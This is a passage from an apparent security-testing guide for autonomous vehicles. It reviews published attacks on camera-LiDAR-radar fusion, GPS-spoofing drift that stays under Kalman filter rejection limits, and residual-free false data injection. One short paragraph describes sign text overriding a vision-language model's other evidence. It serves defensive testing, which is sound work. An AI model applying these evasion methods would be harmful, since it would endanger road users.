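Cheng and colleagues suspect that the image encoder explains the difference between the models. Both versions of BEVFusion use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, so a pattern on the road can influence the features of a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the other models use ResNet, which responds more to local detail. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. They therefore recommend ResNet, although their evidence is a new sensitivity map and they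 did not repeat the patch attack. A customer who knew only that two products used "mid-level camera-LiDAR fusion" could not have predicted which one was vulnerable to a pattern painted on the road.

The patches also have a short range, so a test at only one distance could be misleading. A large patch on the road cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 m, 9% at 9.5 m and almost nothing at 10 m. On a vehicle, a patch with 0.5 m sides lowered the target's score by 72% at 8 m and 4% at 15 m, but one twice as wide and twice as high still lowered it by 78% at 15 m.

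To test the attack physically, Cheng and colleagues photographed volunteers on a closed road, with and without a printed patch on the ground. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames of nuScenes data with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The experiment did not use a moving car, so it provides little evidence of what a complete vehicle would have done.

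Some experimental vehicles interpret the scene with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. In 2026, researchers found that text on a sign can override other evidence in such models, which gives the camera another way to dominate the other sensors. Tests that use blur or an optimised patch don't cover this, so a team using such a model should also test with signs whose wording contradicts what the other sensors detect.

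### False LiDAR points

Attacks on the LiDAR alone can also succeed, even when the camera images are perfect. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added false points above a car's roof to hide the car from MVX-Net, a mid-level fusion model. They simulated the attack on KITTI, a public driving dataset, with full knowledge of the model. To keep the attack physically plausible, they allowed false points only where the sensor's beams could have recorded them, with at most one point per beam.

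With 20 added points, the attack hid 39 of 100 randomly chosen cars. With 200 points, the limit in the delivery van's threat model, it hid 99. Most of the gain came with the first 100 points.

Distant cars were easier to hide, probably because they return fewer genuine LiDAR points to offset the false ones. Printed patches work less well at a distance because they appear smaller in the image. Testing the LiDAR attack only at the distances used for camera attacks would therefore miss the longer distances at which it works best.

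The 99% figure shows that MVX-Net has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could exploit it in traffic. The algorithm calculated the false points for each car from a recording, and it could start again from new random positions if the first attempt failed. An attacker at the roadside would have to choose the points before knowing exactly what the LiDAR was about to measure, and would have to keep the car hidden from one frame to the next.

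The frustum attack requires no knowledge of the model. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a detected van could be almost anywhere along a frustum, a slice of space that starts at the camera and widens with distance. The adversary places false LiDAR points inside this frustum, in front of the real van or behind it, where an object is already consistent with the camera image.

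The late-fusion rule described earlier shows why this works. The rule accepts a LiDAR box if that box overlaps the camera's box in the image. Suppose the real van is straight ahead at 40 m, and false LiDAR points indicate a van of the same size at 30 m. The nearer van would look 4/3 as wide and as high, so the camera's box fits inside the false one and fills (3/4)², or 56%, of its area. If the rule requires an overlap of at least 50%, it accepts a van that is 10 m too close. If the false van were at 20 m, the overlap would be only 25% and the rule would reject the match. The camera therefore limits how far the adversary can shift the van, but smaller shifts are still possible.

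Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion*, tested this attack on three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models that merged their data at different stages. Every system was significantly vulnerable, although the attack used only tens of false points. Repeating the attack consistently over time also misled the tracking software and the vehicle's control. The attack got past existing defences against LiDAR spoofing as well, because the camera and LiDAR data still both indicated a van.

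Yang, Ji and colleagues doubted that scattering points inside the camera's view, as the frustum attack does, would reliably deceive a model, so they optimised theirs. A tester should try both, because the frustum attack shows what an outsider can do and the optimised points come closer to the worst case.

### Whether fusion helps against a single-sensor attack

Researchers who have compared fusion models with single-sensor models disagree about which are more robust. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, concluded that fusion usually makes a detector more robust. They built four detectors on the same base network, YOLOv4, to find objects in the two-dimensional image. On unaltered data from Waymo's public dataset, the camera-only model had an mAP of 0.322 and the LiDAR-only model 0.238. The two fusion models, which merged the data at different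 stages, reached 0.361 and 0.350. When one sensor was attacked, both fusion models were also more robust than the model that used only that sensor.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied object detection, action recognition and sentiment analysis, with three sources of data for each. A worst-case change to one source could defeat the model even though the other two were clean. Under the same attack, a model with three sources did not necessarily do better than a model with one.

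Strictly speaking, "usually" and "not necessarily" can both be true. The experiments also differ in ways that would push the results apart.

The models also differ in how they learned to weigh their sensors. Wang and colleagues trained their YOLOv4 models from scratch because pre-training on ordinary photographs might have biased them towards the camera and led them to ignore the LiDAR. This made the comparison cleaner, but a commercial system may well have that dependence on the camera. Park and colleagues objected that the 2020 fusion model simply combined existing architectures and was less accurate than AVOD. The revised version of the 2020 paper does include AVOD, which Wang and colleagues found very vulnerable through either sensor. But they had no straightforward single-sensor version of AVOD for comparison, so their finding that fusion helps is based on the YOLOv4 models.

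The attacks also differed in strength and form. For object detection, Yang, Lin and colleagues let the adversary change every value by up to 16 of 256 levels. Wang and colleagues noted that all their models do very badly when the adversary can make large changes to the whole image. A test at one high strength would therefore miss any advantage from fusion. The form of the attack can reverse the ranking of fusion and camera-only models. Against the patch on a vehicle, five of the six fusion models that Cheng and colleagues tested kept a slightly higher score for the target than the camera-only BEVFormer did, although none kept a score high enough to detect it. Against the patch on the road, BEVFormer's mAP hardly changed, ending at 0.514, while that of BEVFusion-PKU, which also used LiDAR, fell to 0.353.

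The choice of baseline matters most. Wang and colleagues tested whether a fusion model beats the attacked sensor working alone. A stricter test compares it with the unattacked sensor working alone, since an attack on the camera does not affect a LiDAR-only detector. Their better fusion model could lose about a third of its mAP, falling from 0.361 to 0.238, before LiDAR alone would do better. Other systems have a much smaller margin. On the standard nuScenes benchmark, BEVFusion-PKU scores 0.679 with both sensors and 0.649 with LiDAR alone, so a camera attack that lowers its score by more than about 4% makes it worse than LiDAR alone. In the traffic-light scene, the patch on the road lowered its score by 57%.

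## Testing with several sensors, or their timing, manipulated together

To counter attacks on one sensor, Zhou and colleagues recommend that fusion systems estimate each sensor's reliability at any moment and monitor whether the sensors agree. This only helps if at least one sensor is still accurate. According to Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, the basic assumption behind fusion as a defence is that nobody attacks, or can attack, all the sources at once.

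A joint test therefore has to establish whether an adversary can corrupt all the sources consistently, so that a check for disagreement finds nothing.

### One object, several measurements

An object's colours and outline in the camera image, its LiDAR points and its radar echo all come from the same surfaces. Smooth metal reflects radar almost like a mirror, so a tilted surface sends most of the energy away from the receiver.

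An adversary who chooses an object's shape, surface and position chooses what the camera and the LiDAR both measure. Combining separate attacks on each sensor is much harder. For example, a sticker barely changes the LiDAR data, and a laser aimed at the LiDAR has to work at the same moment as whatever misleads the camera.

The adversary also loses some freedom, since a change of shape that hides the object from the LiDAR may make it more obvious to the camera. Finding a shape that works for both is an optimisation problem. Write *S* for the altered object, *S*₀ for the normal one and *v* for the viewing conditions, such as distance and angle. In general terms, the adversary solves:

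minimise over *S*: average over *v* of [*L*_hide(*S*, *v*) + *λL*_shape(*S*)], with distance(*S*, *S*₀) ≤ *ε*

*L*_hide is the detector's confidence that the target is there. In a late-fusion system, it can be the sum of the confidences from the separate detectors. *L*_shape penalises jagged surfaces, which are hard to manufacture and look odd, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. The limit *ε* keeps the altered object close to the normal one, and some attacks have a similar limit on colour. Averaging over *v* makes the object work throughout the vehicle's approach.

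The optimiser uses gradients, which describe how a small change in shape would change the detector's confidence. Many LiDAR models first count the points in each cell of a grid, and that count jumps whenever a point crosses a cell boundary, so it has no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation. Their attack then hid a traffic cone in all 100 test scenes, while a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, hid it in only 9. If a joint attack fails, a security team should check whether the search method was too weak before concluding that the detector is robust.

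### A dented traffic cone

MSF-ADV, the attack by Cao and colleagues, changes only an object's shape and not its colours, because strange colours attract attention and are hard to print accurately. They started from digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and allowed each point on the surface to move by up to 2 cm along each axis, or about 3.5 cm overall.

Cao and colleagues attacked late-fusion systems assembled from two LiDAR models and two camera models in the open-source driving platforms Baidu Apollo and Autoware. They had full knowledge of the models. They counted an attack as successful only if both the LiDAR model and the camera model missed the object, which leaves any fusion rule without a detection to use. They inserted each object 7 m ahead of the vehicle in 100 recorded KITTI scenes where the systems always detected the normal version.

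The cone and the bench went undetected in all 100 scenes, and the toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the models. With a limit of 0.5 cm instead of 2 cm, the attack still hid the cone in 76 scenes. Random dents of about the same size as the optimised ones hid it in 8, so damage alone does not explain the result.

The physical evidence is thinner. Early in the project, the researchers drove a car with a LiDAR around a 3D-printed cube with 75 cm sides. An older Apollo LiDAR model detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. They then lost access to the car. To test camera and LiDAR together, they printed the altered cone at less than one-sixth of full size and put it on a miniature road. It evaded both models at 18 of 20 positions, all equivalent to about 3 m from a real vehicle, while the normal cone was detected at 19. In a simulator, a vehicle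 running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none. The researchers never drove a car with both sensors towards a full-size cone.

### Objects on a car's roof

An object can also hide something larger than itself. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, put a digital object on the roofs of cars to make a detector miss them. They optimised the object's shape and colours, keeping it within 0.8 m of its centre horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. A single design had to work on every car in a dataset, so that an adversary would not need to know the scene in advance.

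The detector, MMF, merges camera and LiDAR features inside the network. The researchers tested it on 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH, a dataset recorded in North American cities. The object always appeared in both sensors' data, but the researchers varied which sensor's features the optimiser was set to corrupt. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that MMF then missed.

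| Detector | Target of the optimisation | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR only | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera only | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |

On XENITH, attacking the camera and LiDAR together was hardly more effective than attacking the camera alone. Nearly all of the joint attack's effect came through the images. A tester who reports only the combined figure would miss this and might spend money on protecting the LiDAR.

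In the last row, adding a camera made the detector much more resistant to an attack aimed at the LiDAR. When both sensors were attacked, the fused detector did about as badly as the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and much worse on XENITH.

These success rates are far below those of MSF-ADV, but the task was harder. MSF-ADV fitted an object to a particular scene and had to hide only that object. Tu and colleagues used one design for thousands of cars, and most of each car was still visible. A design made for one dataset hid only 13% to 14% of cars in the other. Tu and colleagues did not physically build the object.

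The object also made the detector report cars that did not exist, some far away. MMF attaches image features to LiDAR points by projecting one onto the other. A distant point may lie only a few pixels from the rooftop object in the image, so a small mismatch gives that point the object's corrupted features. At least one false car appeared in 4% of the attacks on KITTI and 12% on XENITH.

### Hiding a car from camera, LiDAR and radar

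In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested a system that already included radar, the obvious next defence. They placed flat panels with a colour pattern and a smooth metal surface near a parked car. The pattern misled the camera model, and the panels added false LiDAR points and blocked genuine ones. The metal deflected part of the radar signal, which weakened the echo from the car. Radar software ignores weak echoes because trees and lamp posts would otherwise cause constant false alarms, so the attack did not have to block the whole car.

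The optimiser set the panels' number, size, position, angle and pattern, with a penalty for more or larger panels. The result was two panels with a total area of about 0.25 m². The researchers knew the detection models in full, chose the roads and simulated the approach beforehand.

For the physical test, a car carrying all three sensors drove towards the parked car, closing from 30 m to 5 m, at two locations. Drones held the panels in place. The fusion rule was as favourable to detection as possible, counting the parked car as detected if any one of the three models found it.

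| Share of frames with the car detected | No attack (343 frames) | Attack (351 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| Any of the three | Not reported | 10% |

The attack succeeded in 90% of frames. No model detected the car from more than 15 m away, and the system detected it in 24% of frames between 10 m and 5 m. The result hardly changed at speeds from 5 to 20 mph (about 2 to 9 m/s), or when the researchers misplaced the panels by 15 cm or turned them by 12 degrees. Panels disguised as advertising and fixed to the parked car worked about as well as panels on drones.

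This is the strongest physical evidence so far that three different sensors can fail together, but it comes from one target car at two locations. Successive frames from the same approach look very similar, so the 351 frames provide much less evidence than 351 independent trials would.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the attack on 100 KITTI scenes, with simulated radar, and hid the target in 94% of cases. For comparison, they tried a rooftop object designed to fool only the camera and LiDAR. It hid almost every car from the camera and about half from the LiDAR, but it never defeated the full system because the radar still detected every car. A team that tests a three-sensor system with a two-sensor object would therefore get an excellent score without measuring how well the system resists an adversary who also plans for the radar.

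The delivery van's threat model has a similar gap. It allows the adversary only one object, up to 1 m across, so it would have excluded the attack by Zhu and colleagues, which used two much smaller objects.

### When the detector remembers

The models on that test car processed data from each moment separately, but many newer detectors also use earlier data. One version of BEVFusion, for example, combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine past ones, after shifting the old points to account for the vehicle's movement. The extra points make objects easier to recognise. They also make objects harder to hide, because an attack that corrupts only the current sweep leaves the other nine intact.

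A physical object can also corrupt past sensor data, since it was already there. But the vehicle's sensors recorded it from a different position each time, so the same shape and colours have to work from all of those positions.

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) manipulated camera and LiDAR data together using a digital traffic cone. They used 2D Gaussian splatting to build the cone from about 16,000 small flat discs, each with its own position, direction, size, opacity and colour. They generated both camera images and LiDAR returns from this one model. The cone stayed fixed in the world while the vehicle moved along its recorded path, and they recalculated what each sensor would have measured at every earlier position of the vehicle.

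The researchers attacked three detectors. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction both combine camera images with the current LiDAR sweep and nine or ten past ones. BEVFormer uses only cameras and keeps a running memory of features, which covered 17 to 22 frames in these tests. The attack is white-box, and they fitted a separate cone to each detector.

For BEVFormer, they traced the effect of each colour change back through the detector's memory to the earlier images. On a scale from 0 to 1, they could change each colour value by up to 0.40 for the two fusion detectors and 0.08 for BEVFormer. For the fusion detectors, they also chose among 12 ways of deforming the cone, none of which moved a disc by more than 10 cm.

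The study covers 919 placements of the cone in 436 nuScenes scenes, but Cui and colleagues used most of them to optimise the attack or select the best version. The results come from 181 placements in 86 test scenes, all 6.5 m ahead of the vehicle. The researchers began with 450 test placements and kept only those where all three detectors gave the normal cone a score of at least 0.3. The results therefore exclude the other 60%, where at least one detector already missed the normal cone. An attack succeeds if the score falls below 0.3.

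| Detector | Change to the cone | Score, normal cone | Score, altered cone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | Colour | 0.543 | 0.028 | 100% |
| DeepInteraction | Shape | 0.543 | 0.338 | 34% |
| DeepInteraction | Both | 0.543 | 0.017 | 100% |
| BEVFusion | Colour | 0.443 | 0.368 | 23% |
| BEVFusion | Shape | 0.443 | 0.243 | 60% |
| BEVFusion | Both | 0.443 | 0.180 | 81% |
| BEVFormer | Colour | 0.793 | 0.103 | 85% |

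Random colours that changed the image just as much did not lower any detector's score, so the optimisation is responsible for the effect.

The two fusion detectors fail for different reasons. When Cui and colleagues altered only the camera images, DeepInteraction missed the cone at all 181 placements, so the joint attack didn't need altered LiDAR data to fool it. BEVFusion missed the cone at 44 of 180 placements with altered images, 116 with altered LiDAR data and 148 with both. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that BEVFusion's output depended mostly on LiDAR, although a printed patch on the road had already caused one version of it to fail through the camera.

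Cui and colleagues also report that their attack beats MSF-ADV, which had success rates of 73%, 3% and 42% on the three detectors in the same order. However, the original MSF-ADV fitted an object to each scene, and Cui and colleagues adapted it to produce one cone for all scenes, so these rates, including the 3% on BEVFusion, do not measure the original attack.

### What the history tests show

The clearest evidence that memory preserves an object comes from BEVFormer. Cui and colleagues kept the current image of the altered cone the same and changed only the earlier images. When those showed a normal cone, the detector's score was 0.239 and the attack succeeded in 71% of cases. When they showed the altered cone, the score fell to 0.103 and the success rate rose to 86%. An attack is therefore less effective if the adversary alters the object only at the last moment.

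Optimising the cone through the memory added less. The score fell to 0.103, from 0.125 for a cone optimised without the memory, but successes rose only from 152 to 155 out of 181, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also compared three ways of creating the past LiDAR data for BEVFusion.

| Past LiDAR sweeps | Score, normal cone | Score, altered cone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain no cone | 0.327 | 0.191 | 78% |
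| Contain a copy of the current returns | 0.395 | 0.246 | 59% |
| Recalculated for each earlier position | 0.443 | 0.180 | 82% |

The shortcut of copying the current returns into the past made the attack look much weaker here than it was. Leaving the cone out of the past gives almost the right success rate, but the normal cone then scores only 0.327 on average, so the detector would probably have missed it at many of those placements without any attack. A tester should always run the normal object through the same pipeline and report both scores.

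All of these tests used recorded data. Cui and colleagues did not manufacture the cone, and they altered only the front camera's images. At 10 m, BEVFormer detected even a version optimised for several viewing angles, with an average score of 0.596. The results show that these detectors have the weakness, but a printed cone might be much less effective.

### Attacking the clock

A clock offset makes a system misplace objects even when every measurement is genuine. If a car travels at 20 m/s and its LiDAR data arrive 100 ms late with a false timestamp, a stationary van that is now 40 m ahead appears to be 42 m ahead, because the car has moved 20 × 0.1 = 2 m since the measurement. The software could allow for this movement if the timestamp were correct, and the delay would then do little harm, but a false timestamp leads it to make the wrong correction or none.

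The object's position determines whether the camera reveals the error. The van looks only about 5% smaller at 42 m than at 40 m, so the two sensors' boxes still overlap almost completely and the late-fusion rule accepts the match. But if a pedestrian is standing 10 m ahead and 5 m to the side, the camera places them about 27 degrees off centre and the delayed LiDAR about 23 degrees. A person 0.5 m wide spans less than 3 degrees at that range, so the boxes do not overlap, and the system may drop the pedestrian or report two. A test that uses only objects straight ahead would miss this failure.

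In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) exploited this weakness with an attack called DejaVu, in which the adversary uses the vehicle's internal network to put camera and LiDAR data out of sync. They demonstrated it on automotive network hardware and in a simulator running Autoware, where its effects included collisions and braking for nonexistent obstacles. The attack requires access to the vehicle's network, which the delivery van's threat model rules out only while the compartment is locked.

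Some misalignment between camera and LiDAR data is normal. As Tu and colleagues point out, a camera captures its image in an instant while a rotating LiDAR collects points continuously, so some points are always slightly older or newer than the image. A detector has to tolerate this timing difference, and an adversary can hide a small delay within the same tolerance.

A timing test should delay one sensor in small steps and record when detection starts to fail. It should also delay all the sensors by the same amount, which keeps their data consistent with one another but still leaves the car's estimate of every object's position off by 2 m. Only a trustworthy clock or a source outside the delayed group can reveal this error.

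The same problem can arise inside a single camera. Some cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them so that both bright and dark areas are visible. In 2026, researchers studied pulsed light as an attack on these cameras. A pulse that coincides with one exposure and misses the next gives the camera two conflicting versions of the scene to merge. A steady light of the same average brightness might be harmless, and tests with constant lighting would not expose this weakness.

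### Two cameras with the same blind spot

Agreement between two sensors is weak evidence when both can make the same mistake. A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side, and it calculates distance from how far an object shifts between their images:

distance = *f* × *B* / *d*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras in metres and *d* the shift in pixels. With *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.3, an object 20 m away shifts by 15 pixels. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, neighbouring stripes look identical. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 10 or 20 pixels and calculates a distance of 30 m or 15 m, even though both images are genuine and neither camera is faulty.

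The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this ambiguity. A team led by Sara Rampazzi found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one demonstration, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can cause this error, and an ordinary fence can cause it by accident. The announcement gives no success rates, and the team is due to present the full study in November.

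A team that counts a stereo pair as two independent sources in its threat model should therefore count it as one.

### Recorded data, a simulator or a test track

Testing on recorded data is the cheapest way to start. The team can insert an adversarial object into hundreds of scenes and compare each result with the result for the same scene containing a normal object. The recorded vehicle can't brake or steer in response, so this method measures missed detections but not what the vehicle would do next. The results are also only as good as the artificial sensor data, as the copied LiDAR sweeps showed.

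In a simulator, the vehicle reacts, and the team can delay sensors or cause collisions without endangering anyone. Repeated runs can still seem more varied than they are. Cao and colleagues' 100 collisions all involved the same cone on the same single-lane road, so they show that the result is repeatable under those conditions but provide little evidence about other roads.

Only a physical test includes real reflections, printed colours and objects that move in the wind. It is also the most convincing way to test radar, since both the rooftop comparison and the KITTI results of Zhu and colleagues used simulated radar. But a closed track is expensive, and the team can try only a few scenes.

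It makes sense to use recorded data to search for attacks, run the successful ones in a simulator, and test the most harmful few on a track. If a physical attack fails, testers should check whether the object was badly made or placed before concluding that the detector is safe.

The number of approaches matters too. If an attack fails in all 10 independent approaches, its true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 independent approaches, with the attack failing in every one.

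## Testing position and tracking filters against small, persistent errors

A position filter builds each estimate on the previous one, so an error that gets in can stay and grow. An adversary can therefore do as much damage with many small false measurements as with one large one, which the filter would probably reject.

In *Drift with Devil*, a study of satellite spoofing against automated cars, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) point out that the car's detector only looks for obstacles. To stay on the road, the car relies on localisation, the estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong by a metre or two, the car can leave the road or enter the oncoming lane even while it correctly detects every object around it.

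### Predict, compare, correct

A Kalman filter repeats three steps. It predicts the new position from the old one and the vehicle's motion. It compares the prediction with a new measurement, such as a satellite fix, and the difference between them is the residual. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the residual, called the gain. For a single coordinate:

- Predict: *x*_pred = *x*_old + motion
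- Compare: *r* = *z* − *x*_pred
- Correct: *x*_new = *x*_pred + *K* × *r*, where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *z* is the measurement, *P* is the prediction's error variance and *R* is the measurement's error variance. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction in place of one sensor. When the prediction is uncertain, *P* and the gain are large, and the next measurement moves the estimate further.

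One very bad fix could distort the estimate, so most filters reject measurements with large residuals. The common chi-squared test rejects a measurement if *r*² / (*P* + *R*) exceeds a threshold. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual value. For one coordinate, this limits the residual to 1.96 standard deviations and also rejects about 5% of uncorrupted measurements. A limit of three standard deviations rejects about 0.3% of them.

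### A drift of 0.2 m per step

Suppose a filter has a gain of 0.2, its residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and it rejects any residual above 1.5 m. If an adversary suddenly shifts the satellite position by 2.8 m, the filter rejects the fix. But the adversary can reach 2.8 m gradually by keeping the false position 1.0 m ahead of the filter's prediction.

| Step | Error in false fix | Error in prediction | Residual | Error in new estimate |
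|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 | 1.6 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 | 2.8 m | 1.8 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |

The filter accepts every one of these fixes. The delivery van has 0.75 m of room on each side of its lane, so the fourth fix puts it over the line. If the attack stops after the tenth, the next genuine fix is 2.0 m from the prediction and the filter rejects it. It keeps rejecting accurate fixes until its uncertainty grows enough to widen the limit or other software resets it.

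A second, uncorrupted source of absolute position limits the drift. In the van, this is the LiDAR map matching. Suppose its gain is also 0.2. If the estimate is wrong by *e* metres, the false fix adds 0.2 × 1.0 m at each step and the LiDAR removes 0.2 × *e*. The two cancel when *e* is 1.0 m, so the drift stops there. That is still too far for the van, which now crosses the line at the seventh step instead of the fourth. At the limit, the satellite residual is +1.0 m and the LiDAR residual is −1.0 m. Both pass the test, and since they are the same size, comparing their sizes can't identify the false source.

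The uncorrupted LiDAR can limit the drift only if its gain is high enough. With a gain of only 0.1, the two corrections would cancel only when the error reached 2.0 m. But after 14 steps the error passes 1.5 m, and the filter starts to reject the LiDAR as an outlier. Without the LiDAR to counter the false fixes, the estimate again drifts by 0.2 m per step.

### Averaging the residuals

Under this attack, the residuals stay at +1.0 m instead of scattering around zero. Without an attack, the mean of ten residuals would have a standard error of 0.5 / √10, or about 0.16 m, so a mean of 1.0 m is about 6.3 standard errors from zero. A windowed test, which averages recent residuals, would detect an attack that the single-step test misses ten times in a row.

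An adversary who knows about the window can keep the mean just below its limit. If the alarm sounds at three standard errors, the window length determines how much drift remains possible:

| Window | Largest mean residual that passes | Drift per step | Drift over the whole window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.50 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 10 steps | 0.47 m | 0.095 m | 0.95 m |
| 100 steps | 0.15 m | 0.03 m | 3.0 m |

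A long window forces a slower average drift, but the adversary can use up the whole allowance in the first few steps, so it makes sense to run short and long windows together.

The example simplifies a real filter by using one coordinate, a constant gain and a fixed rejection limit, whereas a chi-squared test widens the limit when uncertainty grows. It treats ordinary errors as independent from step to step, but satellite signals that reflect off buildings can cause errors in the same direction for many steps, and a windowed test will then raise false alarms. It also assumes the adversary can hold the residual at exactly 1.0 m. With the usual scatter around that value, about one false fix in six would have a residual above 1.5 m and be rejected. This would slow the drift, and the rejections would be a warning, since the filter normally rejects only about one fix in 370.

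### Tracks that absorb the error

The boxes from a learned detector usually go to a tracking filter, which estimates where each object is and how fast it is moving. Small errors in the boxes can become a large error in the estimated speed.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and an adversary shifts the detector's box 0.1 m further from the road in every frame. At 10 frames per second, the tracker soon estimates that the pedestrian is walking away at 1 m/s, and the planner may not slow the vehicle. After five frames the box is only 0.5 m out of place, so a test that counts missed pedestrians would record no failure.

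Averaging the residuals helps less here, because once the estimated speed has adjusted, each prediction includes the false motion and the residual shrinks towards zero. The same can happen in a position filter that estimates the vehicle's own speed, unless another source, such as a wheel sensor, gives a different speed. Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line of sight, so it wouldn't show that the sideways motion is false. A tracking test should therefore compare both estimated speeds and estimated positions with the true values.

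### False data that leave no residual

The adversary in the drift example keeps the residual small, but in some systems an adversary can leave it unchanged. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved this for software that estimates the state of a power grid from many meters (*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, 2009).

The list *z* contains the *m* meter readings, and *x* contains the *n* unknown quantities, such as the voltage angles at different points of the grid. In the simplified linear (DC) model, *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *e* is meter error and the matrix *H* describes how the grid connects the unknowns to the meters. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual *z* − *Hx̂* is too large overall.

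Now suppose the adversary chooses any error *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best fit becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* + *Hc* − *Hx̂* − *Hc* = *z* − *Hx̂*

If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is, because the attack adds nothing to the residual. A stricter alarm threshold therefore does not help detect the attack.

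An adversary may have to change several readings to shift an estimate without leaving a residual. Suppose three meters measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and read 10, 4 and 6. To raise the estimate of *x*₁ by 3, the adversary changes the first reading to 13 and the third to 9. The readings 13, 4 and 9 are consistent, so they leave no residual. If the adversary could change only the first reading, the readings 13, 4 and 6 would be inconsistent and leave a residual.

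Control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters always allows such an attack. On the largest test grid in the study, that is more than 820 of the 1,122 meters. An adversary who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. Liu, Ning and Reiter found attacks that needed only 4 meters, and in most cases 10 were enough to put a specific error into one chosen quantity. An adversary who controlled a random 30% of the meters succeeded about 60% of the time on the largest grid and 10% of the time on a smaller one.

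The adversary also has to know *H*. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version, stress that this is hard because a grid's layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns, the current layout is normally available only in control centres, and many meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something looks wrong. The linear model is less accurate for large grids. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) explains that with the full nonlinear equations, the adversary must also work out how the meters would respond to the false state.

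The same algebra applies to any fused estimate, and it underlies the limit on how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. As with the two range sensors, equal shifts in the van's satellite and LiDAR map positions leave the two in agreement, so they differ only from the filter's prediction. The adversary cannot change that prediction directly, but every false correction moves the next prediction, so a slow attack gradually removes this difference too.

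### Low confidence and the take-over effect

Shen and colleagues tested whether a slow attack works against a filter built for real traffic. Their main target was the position filter in Baidu Apollo, which combines inertial readings with one satellite fix and five LiDAR map positions per second. The filter's published accuracy is 5.4 cm.

The researchers divided a recorded drive into windows of ten satellite fixes and searched exhaustively for the most harmful false position at each fix. In 76% of the windows, even these positions moved the filter's estimate by less than 0.895 m, the distance that takes a car off a local road. The first false fix moved it by at most 6 cm, and the next five LiDAR positions quickly corrected the error. On artificial data without sensor noise, the false positions never moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm.

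In 14% of the windows, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 m, and the error grew exponentially. The filter had begun to reject the LiDAR positions as outliers and follow the false satellite fixes alone. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It mostly occurred when the filter's position estimate was already uncertain or LiDAR map-matching confidence was low.

The drift example shows how much low confidence helps an adversary. A gain of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m correspond to *P* = 0.05 and *R* = 0.20. If *P* rises to 0.20, the gain rises to 0.5 and the three-standard-deviation limit rises from 1.5 m to about 1.9 m. The largest step an adversary can cause without rejection then rises from 0.3 m to about 0.95 m.

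An adversary outside the car cannot see the filter's uncertainty, so Shen and colleagues designed an attack in which the adversary watches the car from a vehicle behind it. The adversary applies a constant false offset until the car visibly strays from the middle of its lane, which suggests that the filter is in an uncertain period, and then increases the offset rapidly. Each stage alone succeeded in at most about 14% of attempts, but together they took the car off the road in 98% of attempts on the Apollo recording.

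Across six recordings, with two minutes for each attack, at least 97% of attempts would have taken the car off the road and at least 91.3% would have put it in the oncoming lane. These figures use the attack settings that worked best on each recording, which an adversary could not know beforehand. The researchers got a more realistic estimate by choosing the settings on four recordings and trying them on a fifth. The average rates were then 84.2% and 80.7%, compared with 98.6% and 95.9% when the settings were chosen with hindsight.

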